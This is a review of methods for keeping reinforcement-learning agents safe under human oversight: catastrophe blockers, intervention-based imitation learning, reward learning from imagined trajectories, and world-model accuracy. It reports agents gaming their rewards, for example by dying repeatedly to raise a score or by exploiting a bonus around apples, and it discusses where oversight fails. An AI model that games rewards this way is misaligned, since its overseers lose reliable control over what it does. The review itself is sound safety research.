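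Blocking was only partly successful in Road Runner. The death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames. An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse. After 16 million frames, the agent reached situations unlike those in the training data, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Dying happened to raise the score, so the agent learned to die repeatedly. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. A few labelling mistakes by two attentive experts had apparently made a large difference.

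Good results on test examples can hide this kind of weakness. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained a blocker on 1,000 human-supervised steps in a small grid world where the agent had to stay out of the water. The blocker caught every bad action in the test examples, but the agent still ended up in a catastrophic state 22 times during training, probably because it met situations that the test examples didn't cover. In a simpler grid world, this happened 7 times. A conventional agent with a blocker had far more catastrophes, 157 and 54 respectively, because it didn't first learn a model of its surroundings and use it to plan.

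### Why a penalty doesn't replace blocking

Blocking every unsafe action takes a lot of work, but replacing it with a large penalty did not eliminate catastrophes when Saunders and colleagues tried it in three games. Their agents were free to cause catastrophes and received a penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game. In principle, such an agent should stop after a small number of catastrophes, but in all three games the catastrophe rate fell and then levelled off above zero.

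The researchers traced the problem in Pong to "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops collecting examples of what happens there. Its network keeps changing as it trains, so it eventually tries the zone again and has to relearn the penalty. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

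To check this explanation, they counted how often an agent attempted a catastrophe with learning switched on and with it switched off. They also compared an agent that picked actions at random, according to the probabilities it assigned them, with one that always took the most probable action.

| Attempted catastrophes per game of Pong | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
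| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers also froze the agent's network, and a frozen agent can't improve. The Blocker avoids this problem because it is a separate network that stops changing once it is trained.

### The labour formula

The person's total time is the time needed to judge one observation multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are harmless, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones to learn from. If only one observation in every ρ shows an attempted catastrophe, the person has to judge ρ observations to label one. The total time is therefore

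$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. Saunders and colleagues worked this out for the new agent in their Pong experiment and for a hypothetical agent that had already learned, in a similar game, to avoid the forbidden zone.

| | New agent | Agent that already avoids the zone |
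|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| Total time | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| Time per labelled catastrophe | 2.2 minutes | 22 hours |

The 111 days assume someone watching around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take 333 days to teach a classifier the simple rule that a paddle shouldn't go near the bottom of the screen. The second agent is much safer than the first, so each useful label takes about 600 times as long to collect. Even at about 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human limit, the labelling would take 14 days.

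A person has to watch for longer when a game has dangers in many places. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. The researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

Because of these times, Saunders and colleagues suggested an agent that seeks out catastrophes early. If the person blocks every attempt, nobody gets hurt. But the Blocker still needs 120 examples, and the person could miss any of them. Someone who catches 99% of attempts has only a 30% chance of catching all 120. For a 99% chance of catching them all, the person could miss no more than about one attempt in 12,000. Seeking out catastrophes saves hours of watching, but the person still has to be this accurate.

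Another remedy is to let the person take a break while the agent is far from danger. Saunders and colleagues warn that the rule for calling the person back must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe. In some environments, the system could automatically block any action that leads somewhere unfamiliar and let a person judge it later, so that nobody has to stand by.

### Who decides when to step in

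Robotics researchers have mostly studied a related problem, in which the person takes over the controls and the robot learns from the correction. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018), a person first demonstrated how to land a simulated drone, then stepped in only when the drone went wrong. This took 32% less data on average than demonstrations alone, though the person still had to watch the drone.

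An older method, DAgger, asks an expert what to do in situations the learner gets into, but often carries out the learner's action anyway. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) object in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe during training. It can also make the labels worse, because drivers whose commands only sometimes take effect experience a lag and change how they drive. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes the wheel when the car seems in danger and keeps it until the car is safe again. The car learns from these recoveries.

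The system also records its "doubt" at every takeover, measured by how much several copies of its network disagree about what to do. The average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers becomes a danger threshold. In a driving simulation with stationary cars as obstacles, the trained system had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. High doubt was therefore a useful warning, but the system still had collisions when it started with low doubt. In a short test on a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and two older methods had one each, which is too little data to show which method is safer.

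HG-DAgger relies on a driver who watches all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot call for help instead. It does so when a situation is novel, again measured by disagreement among networks, or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system adjusts both thresholds to match. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

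$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is now the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching to human control and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the person takes in each intervention.

In one test, a simulated robot had to thread a ring over a peg. During training, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 0.88 times per attempt, compared with 1.49 takeovers under HG-DAgger, but the person performed 43.6 actions per attempt instead of 20.3. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each switch takes longer than about 38 actions. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, where ThriftyDAgger saves the most. After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. With a person available to help, each succeeded in all 20 attempts.

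Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. They averaged 9.2 successes with ThriftyDAgger while playing a memory game between requests, and 5.1 with HG-DAgger while giving the robots their full attention. But the robot has to choose its requests well. SafeDAgger, an earlier method that also lets the robot ask, interrupted people 22 times, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and produced only 3 successes.

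These results concern unfinished tasks rather than accidents. ThriftyDAgger's "risk" is the chance that the robot won't get the ring onto the peg, and a robot can complete its task while hurting someone. A fixed budget also limits the number of requests for help, even when more situations than usual are dangerous. The robots in the study could wait for help, and did so for an average of 26 out of 350 steps, but a car in traffic often can't wait.

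Some later methods learn from people when the robot should hand over control. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a robot's uncertainty may not match when a person would step in, so it trains a model to predict human interventions directly. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) uses expert feedback to adjust when the robot hands over. A robot that learns when to request help from a person's past interventions may also fail to request it for dangers that the person tends to miss.

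### From hours to seconds at the controls

A real robot can now learn a task under human supervision in a few hours. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained robot arms to install computer memory and assemble furniture. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The operator intervened often at first and eventually not at all. The robots then succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each task, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Without corrections from the operator, success fell to 48% at installing memory and to zero at assembling a car dashboard, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations.

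HIL-SERL relied on a low-level controller as well as the operator for safety. The controller made it safe for the arm to try random movements, so the operator could concentrate on teaching.

Mobile robots can learn even faster, but with more failures. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a delivery robot to travel along a corridor with about 7 minutes of supervision in a 15-minute session. The robot passed all its emergency-stop tests, but it collided or got stuck in 3 of 20 trials with stationary obstacles and 2 of 20 with a person walking around it.

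In 2026, several groups tried to automate the operator's corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the operator with simple rules based on a single demonstration. Its system, AutoSERL, steers the arm back if it strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL.

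According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), most human effort in this kind of training goes into robots that are stuck rather than in danger. Their system detects when a robot isn't making progress, finds a similar failure in its records of earlier attempts, and steers the robot towards a promising position reached later in that recorded attempt. It cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the success rate from 81% to 88%.

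Its successor, UniIntervene++, keeps learning when to help as the robot improves. It can let the robot continue, steer it towards a demonstrated path, or run a scripted plan. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the system with the other methods in 300 final trials across five tasks.

| Method | Steps under human control during training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
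| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

HIL-SERL and AutoSERL did worse here than in their developers' own tests, so the results depend on the tasks and on how long each method trains. In one of AutoSERL's failures, the gripper closed without picking up a ring, and the system guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, where it continued without the ring. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again. UniIntervene++ still failed in 31 of the 300 trials.

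The most striking saving was in human control, which took up 0.96% of a 29-minute training run for inserting a USB plug, or about 17 seconds. But UniIntervene++ keeps the human override for unsafe situations, which occur mainly early in training, and the override is useful only if someone is watching. Someone may therefore still have to watch for all 29 minutes, with almost nothing to do.

### Attention and reaction time

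A person can block an unsafe action only if they have time to recognise the danger and respond. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the expert can't do this quickly. The overseers in Pong took an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres in that time. Slowing the action down worked for Atari games, but it isn't an option in traffic. Luo and colleagues had a robot use a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower, which was one of their fastest tasks. They considered live corrections impractical and recorded 30 demonstrations instead.

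People sometimes intervene too late even when they have enough time to act. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw this when human experts supervised simulated vehicles. Several times, the expert didn't react in time. At other times, the expert noticed a mistake but seems to have waited to see whether the vehicle would recover, and some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect the delays to grow as the system improves and the expert trusts it more. These observations come from data collection, not a controlled test of vigilance, so they don't show how quickly attention declines. Liu and colleagues also cite fatigue and uneven response times as reasons to automate human oversight, but they didn't measure either.

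If overseers become less attentive as systems improve, they do so just as their task gets harder. The overseer of the safer Pong agent would wait an average of 22 hours between attempted catastrophes and have to catch almost every one.

People may also watch for a lack of progress instead of danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised three simulated tasks, and they tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. That is a sensible way to help a robot finish its task, but a robot can also cause an accident while it is making progress. Their corrections were also unreliable. Judged by how much it helped to complete the task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case.

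A robot also learns the wrong lesson from a late intervention. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path, so it will drift again and need another intervention. To prevent this, they ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each intervention was, then train the robot to avoid the situations that led up to it. This reduced crashes in simulation.

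## Can people judge imagined behaviour instead?

A person who blocks unsafe actions may have less than a second to recognise each one, but someone who judges a video of imagined behaviour can replay it and think for a minute without the delay hurting anyone. Reddy and colleagues built a training method around such videos, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), in which people judge only imagined behaviour.

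### How ReQueST works

The method has five steps:

1. Learn a world model. An agent moves around the training environment without any feedback. From recordings of what happened, a neural network learns how episodes begin and what each action leads to.
2. Synthesize trajectories. A search through the world model finds imagined trajectories whose labels would be informative.
3. Collect labels. A person marks each moment of each trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
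4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, then go back to step 2. The person decides when to stop.
5. Deploy the agent. It uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores them with the reward model, starts on the best one and soon plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The reward model estimates the probability of each label, and the predicted reward is

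$$\hat{R} = p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}} + p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}}$$

The person who labels the clips decides what counts as unsafe, but the designers choose the three reward values in advance. For a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. A place with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe had an expected reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent would stay on neutral ground. For a racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, because they didn't want the car to drive too cautiously. The same probabilities then give 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so the car takes the risk.

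Labelling also lets the person inspect the reward model before any agent acts on it. They see clips of the behaviour it currently rates best and worst, and can correct it. They can reasonably stop labelling when those ratings look right and the clips with uncertain ratings are also hard for a person to judge.

### Choosing what to imagine

In step 2, the search looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

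$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ estimates how useful the labels would be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$ and included one trajectory from each in every round of labelling.

| Version of *J* | What it searches for | What the clip showed in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
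| Most uncertain | Disagreement between copies of the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model rates best | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model rates worst | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Most novel | Distance from the trajectories already labelled | The car stands still |

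The stationary car was novel because the cars in the training data were nearly always moving.

The researchers measured uncertainty by training four copies of the reward model and calculating how far each copy's probabilities were from the average of all four. Suppose the only labels are safe and unsafe. If all four copies give a clip a 50% chance of being unsafe, the uncertainty score is zero because they agree. If two copies give it 90% and two give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the score is about 0.37. The search therefore favours clips on which the copies disagree, since labelling those clips is likely to change some of the copies' predictions.

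In the navigation task, searching for the highest predicted reward prevented a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by doing something people didn't want. The first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was also good. The first high-reward queries therefore landed in the far corner, beyond the goal. Neutral labels for those queries corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

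The second term in the objective keeps the clips realistic. Suppose an ordinary clip has a $J$ of 1 and a probability of 1 in 100, while a bizarre clip has a $J$ of 5 and a probability of 1 in a million. The bizarre clip is 4 points more informative, but its log probability is about 9.2 lower, so it scores higher only if λ is below about 0.43. If λ is zero, the search may produce clips that a person can't interpret or that show something the agent will never encounter, but if λ is very high, the search rarely finds anything surprising.

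The best setting depended on the task. In a test on handwritten digits, an intermediate setting worked best. In the racing game, the researchers got the best results when they allowed only trajectories that the world model would produce. A looser search gave incomprehensible clips even at high values of λ, so they also started every clip from a real recorded frame.

The value of each version of $J$ also varied by task. When the researchers left out one version at a time, dropping the lowest-reward search hurt most in the racing game. In the navigation task, only dropping the uncertainty search made a noticeable difference. The novelty search helped at first with the digits but later wasted labels on images that all looked alike.

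*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most efficient queries rule out candidates for the best policy, rather than reveal the most about the reward in general. By that standard, a clip of reckless driving is usually not worth asking about, since no serious candidate would drive like that. Skipping such clips would also spare people from watching them. But the racing result suggests that a reward model may need some flagrantly bad examples to recognise danger at all, and when the subject is more disturbing than a car on grass, those are the examples that people would find hardest to watch.

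### Tests with simulated users

In all their experiments, Reddy and colleagues replaced the user with a program that knew the correct labels. They compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only on real trajectories in the training environment. One followed the current reward model and the other moved at random.

The navigation task used a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. During training, the agent started near the goal and seldom went near the trap. For the final test, the researchers moved the starting point to the trap's corner. The baselines hadn't learned about any unsafe positions, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

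This is a striking result, but the task strongly favoured ReQueST. The researchers wrote the rules of movement into the program, so the method didn't have to learn a world model. The real agent could cover at most a hundredth of the map's width in one step, but each query was a single step from the starting point to any position on the map. In effect, ReQueST could get a safety label for any spot. Reddy and colleagues describe their comparison of λ values in this task as a sanity check. The digit test also favoured ReQueST, because the baselines could collect labels only for the digits 5 to 9 before a test on 0 to 4, while the researchers had trained ReQueST's image generator on all ten.

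When test conditions matched training conditions in these two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Labels on real trajectories are more useful when those trajectories already cover what the agent will face. The racing game is better evidence for the method. ReQueST outperformed the baselines there even though training and test conditions were always the same, mainly because the baselines rarely left the road and so collected few unsafe examples. Imagined queries therefore seem to help most with dangers an agent seldom meets in training, provided the world model can depict them.

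### Twenty contractors in an arena

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in their 3D apple arena. Their world model had to predict video from the agent's point of view, and people had to understand the predicted video well enough to judge it.

| Work | Contractors | Amount | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena | 20 | 15,000 recordings, about 10 million frames | 160 |
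| Judging clips of random movement | 1 | 500 clips | 8 |
| Judging clips with high or low predicted reward | 1 | 200 clips | 2 |

The contractors who judged clips drew a curve with the mouse to rate how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it got too close to the edge. This gave the reward model far more information than three simple labels would have. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so an agent trained with simple labels had almost nothing to learn from and could barely collect any apples.

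With the curves, the agent collected two of the three apples on average. It had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. The ordinary agent eventually collected all three apples, while one that moved at random collected one and fell in about half its attempts.

Every fall during ReQueST's training was a contractor's mistake. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors that it was very important not to fall off, but also to explore as thoroughly as possible, including the edges. They needed recordings from near the edge so that the world model could learn what it looks like up close. They say they didn't try very hard to prevent mistakes, and suggest paying people to be more careful. The falls were harmless because the arena was simulated, but at a real cliff the same method would move part of the danger from the agent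 to the people who explore for it.

The recordings didn't need to include any falls. The researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model, collected new judgements and got an agent that was about as safe as before. This worked because the contractors had marked being near the edge as bad, so the agent learned to turn back before it reached the drop.

Because of the monotony and motion sickness, the ethics statement recommends good pay, plenty of breaks and shorter shifts spread over more people. Monotony affected the data too. Some contractors spent whole recordings standing idle or moving in a straight line, and the researchers had to check for this.

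In a second version of the arena, the agent received its reward through the distance between two movable blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its agent followed the contractors' judgements instead of the blocks. That agent still bumped into blocks fairly often in the smallest arena, where they were close to the apples.

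The ReQueST agent also found a loophole. Because the curves rewarded closeness, the best strategy would have been to stand next to an apple forever, so the researchers added a bonus for when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped. Such a drop normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. But the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away and then turned back to collect the bonus again. The contractors could not correct this because the bonus was coded separately from the reward model they trained.

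The agent was also slow. Before each stretch of movement, it imagined 128 random sequences of actions, and an episode that would normally last 15 seconds took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. A car couldn't plan this way in traffic, although faster hardware or a different training method might make it fast enough.

### Asking for a reason as well as a preference

Marking every moment of a clip takes a lot of effort. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, proposed asking people which of two imagined clips they prefer. Their system, MoP-RL, takes the clips from the agent's own planning, which produces many poor sequences of actions before settling on good ones. But they tested it only with a program in place of human judges, and that program never made a mistake and skipped close comparisons.

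*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) used real feedback and also asked people why one clip was better. The idea comes from their earlier paper *How to train your agent*, in which people gave reasons while an agent was learning. That system improved safety without asking more questions, but the agent has to pick the right moment to ask and pause its task while it waits. This is one of the objections to live supervision in their paper *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. Their newer method, DROPJ, asks the questions in a world model, so the agent has no task to pause.

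DROPJ also replaces ReQueST's automatic search for clips. Instead, a person plays the racing game inside the world model and deliberately drives onto the grass as well as along the road. Ten episodes took about five minutes. The program then cuts the episodes into short clips and shows them in random pairs. A person judges whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which is better.

| Answers | Training label μ |
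|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe and equally good, or both are unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The label is the target for the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first clip. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, that probability is

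$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With a label of 0.75, the reward model matches the target when the first clip's total is about 1.1 (ln 3) higher than the second's. With a label of 1, no finite difference is enough, so training keeps pushing the two totals apart. Safety therefore counts for more than ordinary preferences such as driving further.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem. Their proof shows that training puts more pressure on the reward model to fit the answers about safety, which is useful but doesn't guarantee the car will drive safely. The labels also don't record how unsafe a clip is. If one car touches the kerb and the other drives deep into the grass, both clips are unsafe and the label is 0.5, so the reward model doesn't learn from that pair which was worse.

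The researchers measured how long each kind of feedback took before it produced its best result.

| Method | Answers | Average time per answer | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, with a label for each moment | 3,675 | 1.66 s | 102 min |
| Preferences, no "equal" option | 500 | 7.09 s | 59 min |
| Preferences, with an "equal" option | 500 | 7.36 s | 62 min |
| DROPJ | 500 | 7.88 s | 66 min |

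ReQueST's user also waited about 242 minutes while the computer searched for clips, or more than three minutes per clip. This brought the user's total time to nearly six hours, compared with about 71 minutes for DROPJ, including the time spent playing.

Adding the safety questions to preferences with an "equal" option took only about half a second more per answer and made the car safer. It spent a smaller share of its steps on the grass than the cars trained on plain preferences, either without the "equal" option (p = 0.0036) or with it (p = 0.0215). It slowed down for turns where the other cars sometimes slid off the road. But it covered less of the track than the car trained on plain preferences with the "equal" option (p = 0.0058).

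These figures compare ten drives by the best model from each method, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining or with feedback from different people. One person gave the original feedback. A second person labelled the DROPJ clips independently, and the car trained on those labels never touched the grass and scored about the same. That is encouraging, but two people are a small sample, and both understood the instructions well.

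The two labellers saw the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them because the clips were ambiguous or the world model had produced nonsense. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe. The disagreement about safe pairs mattered little, because DROPJ's performance fell only slightly when the researchers deliberately changed 60% of those answers. But the method broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The labellers' 2% disagreement was well below that limit, at least on the pairs they felt able to judge.

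A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. People named the most serious hazard in each pair, and the researchers gave each hazard its own weight. With a slightly lower weight for potholes than for grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reversing the weights had the opposite effect. Collisions and potholes were harder to separate. When the researchers lowered the weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, because other vehicles pushed it into them. The number of questions also rose, from 500 with grass alone to 1,000 with potholes and 1,500 with potholes and cars. At about nine seconds each, 1,500 questions take nearly four hours.

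### Where the world model gets its data

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that DROPJ and ReQueST entered no unsafe states during training, while ordinary reinforcement learning spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. But that result covers only training inside the world model. A person or an agent first had to act in the real environment to provide the recordings, and any harm done then should also be counted.

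Reddy and colleagues used random exploration, which was harmless in a game but could be disastrous with a real car. They point out that one world model can serve many tasks, which spreads the damage across them. Labour can be spread in the same way. If ten tasks in the apple arena shared one world model and each needed 10 hours of judging, the total would be 260 hours, or 26 hours per task instead of 170 for a task with its own world model. But sharing a world model reduces only the number of accidents per task. Collecting the data still causes those accidents, so sharing doesn't help if one of them is a catastrophe.

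Leaving out the runs used to train the world model can make MoP-RL look much more efficient. In Liu and colleagues' tests in a simple maze, it needed only 30 training runs for a perfect success rate, compared with 200 for PEBBLE, a method without a world model. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs of random exploration to train its world model, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore, so the totals are 1,030 and 350. If both methods could reuse their exploration for new users with different preferences, the totals would be equal after five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer runs only from the sixth user on.

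Another of their tasks had a simulated robot arm scratch an itch on a person's arm. The robot collected data for its world model over 2,500 runs, in which it sought out unfamiliar situations. MoP-RL also continues to act in the environment while it learns, so it carries out some of the behaviour it learns from, even though its queries are hypothetical. The paper calls the approach safer because the robot doesn't have to carry out a behaviour to ask about it. That is fair for the queries, but the exploration could be dangerous with a real person.

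Recordings of people who already know how to stay safe are a better source of training data for a world model. Rahtz and colleagues warn that this approach won't suit every task. Twenty contractors could explore an arena in parallel, but only a few experts can fly a helicopter, and a world model for aerobatics would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves.

Safe recordings also work best when danger increases gradually. The apple collector could learn from views of the edge, but a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe as soon as it opens its grip. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording what happens with plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain. They add that a robot might stay close enough to the safe behaviour that it never needs to learn much about dropping the cup.

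Kazantzidis and colleagues think the recordings should include some failures, either from past accidents or from controlled tests such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. For their own experiments, they played 600 episodes of the basic racing game and up to 800 of the harder one, driving safely most of the time but sometimes making deliberate mistakes. In the apple experiment, by contrast, recordings without any falls were enough. The difference may be that a view of the edge already shows where the danger is, while a world model that has never seen a collision has little basis for predicting what one would do to the car.

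The amount of data needed depends on the task. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings for the basic racing game from 600 episodes to 25, the resulting world model could barely depict turns, but DROPJ's car stayed on the road and drove almost as well as before. With only 10 episodes, it could hardly drive. The harder game generally needed more data. Rahtz and colleagues found that performance fell gradually as they removed data. Extra judgements stopped helping after about 250 clips, so most of the labour went into exploring the arena.

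Some organisations already have the records they need. Pace and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where nobody could let an agent experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of past treatment. Their method, Sim-OPRL, learns a world model from existing records and asks an expert to compare imagined courses of treatment. It needs no new experiments, so it can use any past mistakes in the records without adding to the harm they caused.

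The records still limit what the method can learn. For the simpler case in which experts compare recorded trajectories, Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{N_{\text{records}}}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{answers}}}}$$

$N_{\text{records}}$ is the number of recorded steps and $N_{\text{answers}}$ is the number of comparisons. $C$ measures how poorly the records cover what the best policy would do. More answers reduce only the second term.

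In the worst case, $C$ is as large as the biggest ratio between how often the best policy would do something and how often it appears in the records. Suppose the best policy would use a drug combination in 10% of cases, but doctors used it in only 0.1%. $C$ could then be as high as 100, and it would take 10,000 times as many records to get the same first term as with a $C$ of 1. If doctors never used the combination, the bound may give no guarantee. Sim-OPRL's own guarantee also depends on how well the records cover the best policy. The method assumes the worst where its models' estimates are uncertain, so it would probably avoid the combination even if every expert preferred the imagined result.

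## How far can judgements of simulated behaviour be trusted?

A judgement about a simulated clip can be wrong for three reasons. The simulator may predict the wrong outcome, the person may be unable to tell what the clip shows, or the person may judge a simulated event differently from a real one, for example by taking it less seriously. Even a perfect simulator would prevent only the first of these errors.

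### Predicting how often a robot succeeds

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from robotics, where developers want to compare control policies without running each one on a real robot. They run a policy inside a world model and compare its success rate there with its real success rate. The usual score is the correlation *r*, which is 1 if the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line.

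Recent world models do well by this measure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations, with GPT-5 judging the simulated videos. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a simulated ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard.

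But a high correlation can hide a consistent error. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.53$$

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 19% of the time. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the figure was 26%. The model is therefore too generous to bad policies, which are the ones a safety check needs to catch.

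Simulation can underestimate or overestimate how well a robot policy performs. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, though that comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy.

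Simulators with hand-written physics have the same problem. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 cases where a simulated attempt and its real counterpart ended differently, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One cause was a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

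*PrimeSim* (2026) estimated success rates to within 2.8 points on average, but it checked them against a physics simulator rather than real robots. Even that error would be too large for rare accidents, because it exceeds the difference between a policy that injures someone in 1% of runs and one that does so in 3%. Success rates also don't measure severity, since a dropped sponge and a crushed hand each count as one failure.

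### Failures that look like successes

A simulator used for a safety query must show harm whenever the action would cause it. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early. They gave the altered actions, or descriptions of them, to 12 versions of various world models. The best version showed a failure in 87% of cases, the two worst in 13%, and the others in 15% to 56%.

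Yang and colleagues call this tendency to predict success "optimism bias" and trace it to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. More training of the same kind can make it worse. After extra training on a particular robot, one model's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures it predicted correctly fell from 49% to 23%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The winning model may also have scored well partly because of poor video quality, since the researchers warned after a pilot study that its videos contained few recognisable successes of any kind.

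The *MiraBench* team assumed that its altered actions would fail, whereas Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried theirs out to check for *World Models Dream of Success*. A world model trained on the standard data rated 80% of 484 confirmed failures in a physics simulator as likely successes. Training it on altered actions and their true outcomes cut this to an average of 38% over four training runs. In tests with a real robot arm that moved a cup, the share of failures that the model depicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%.

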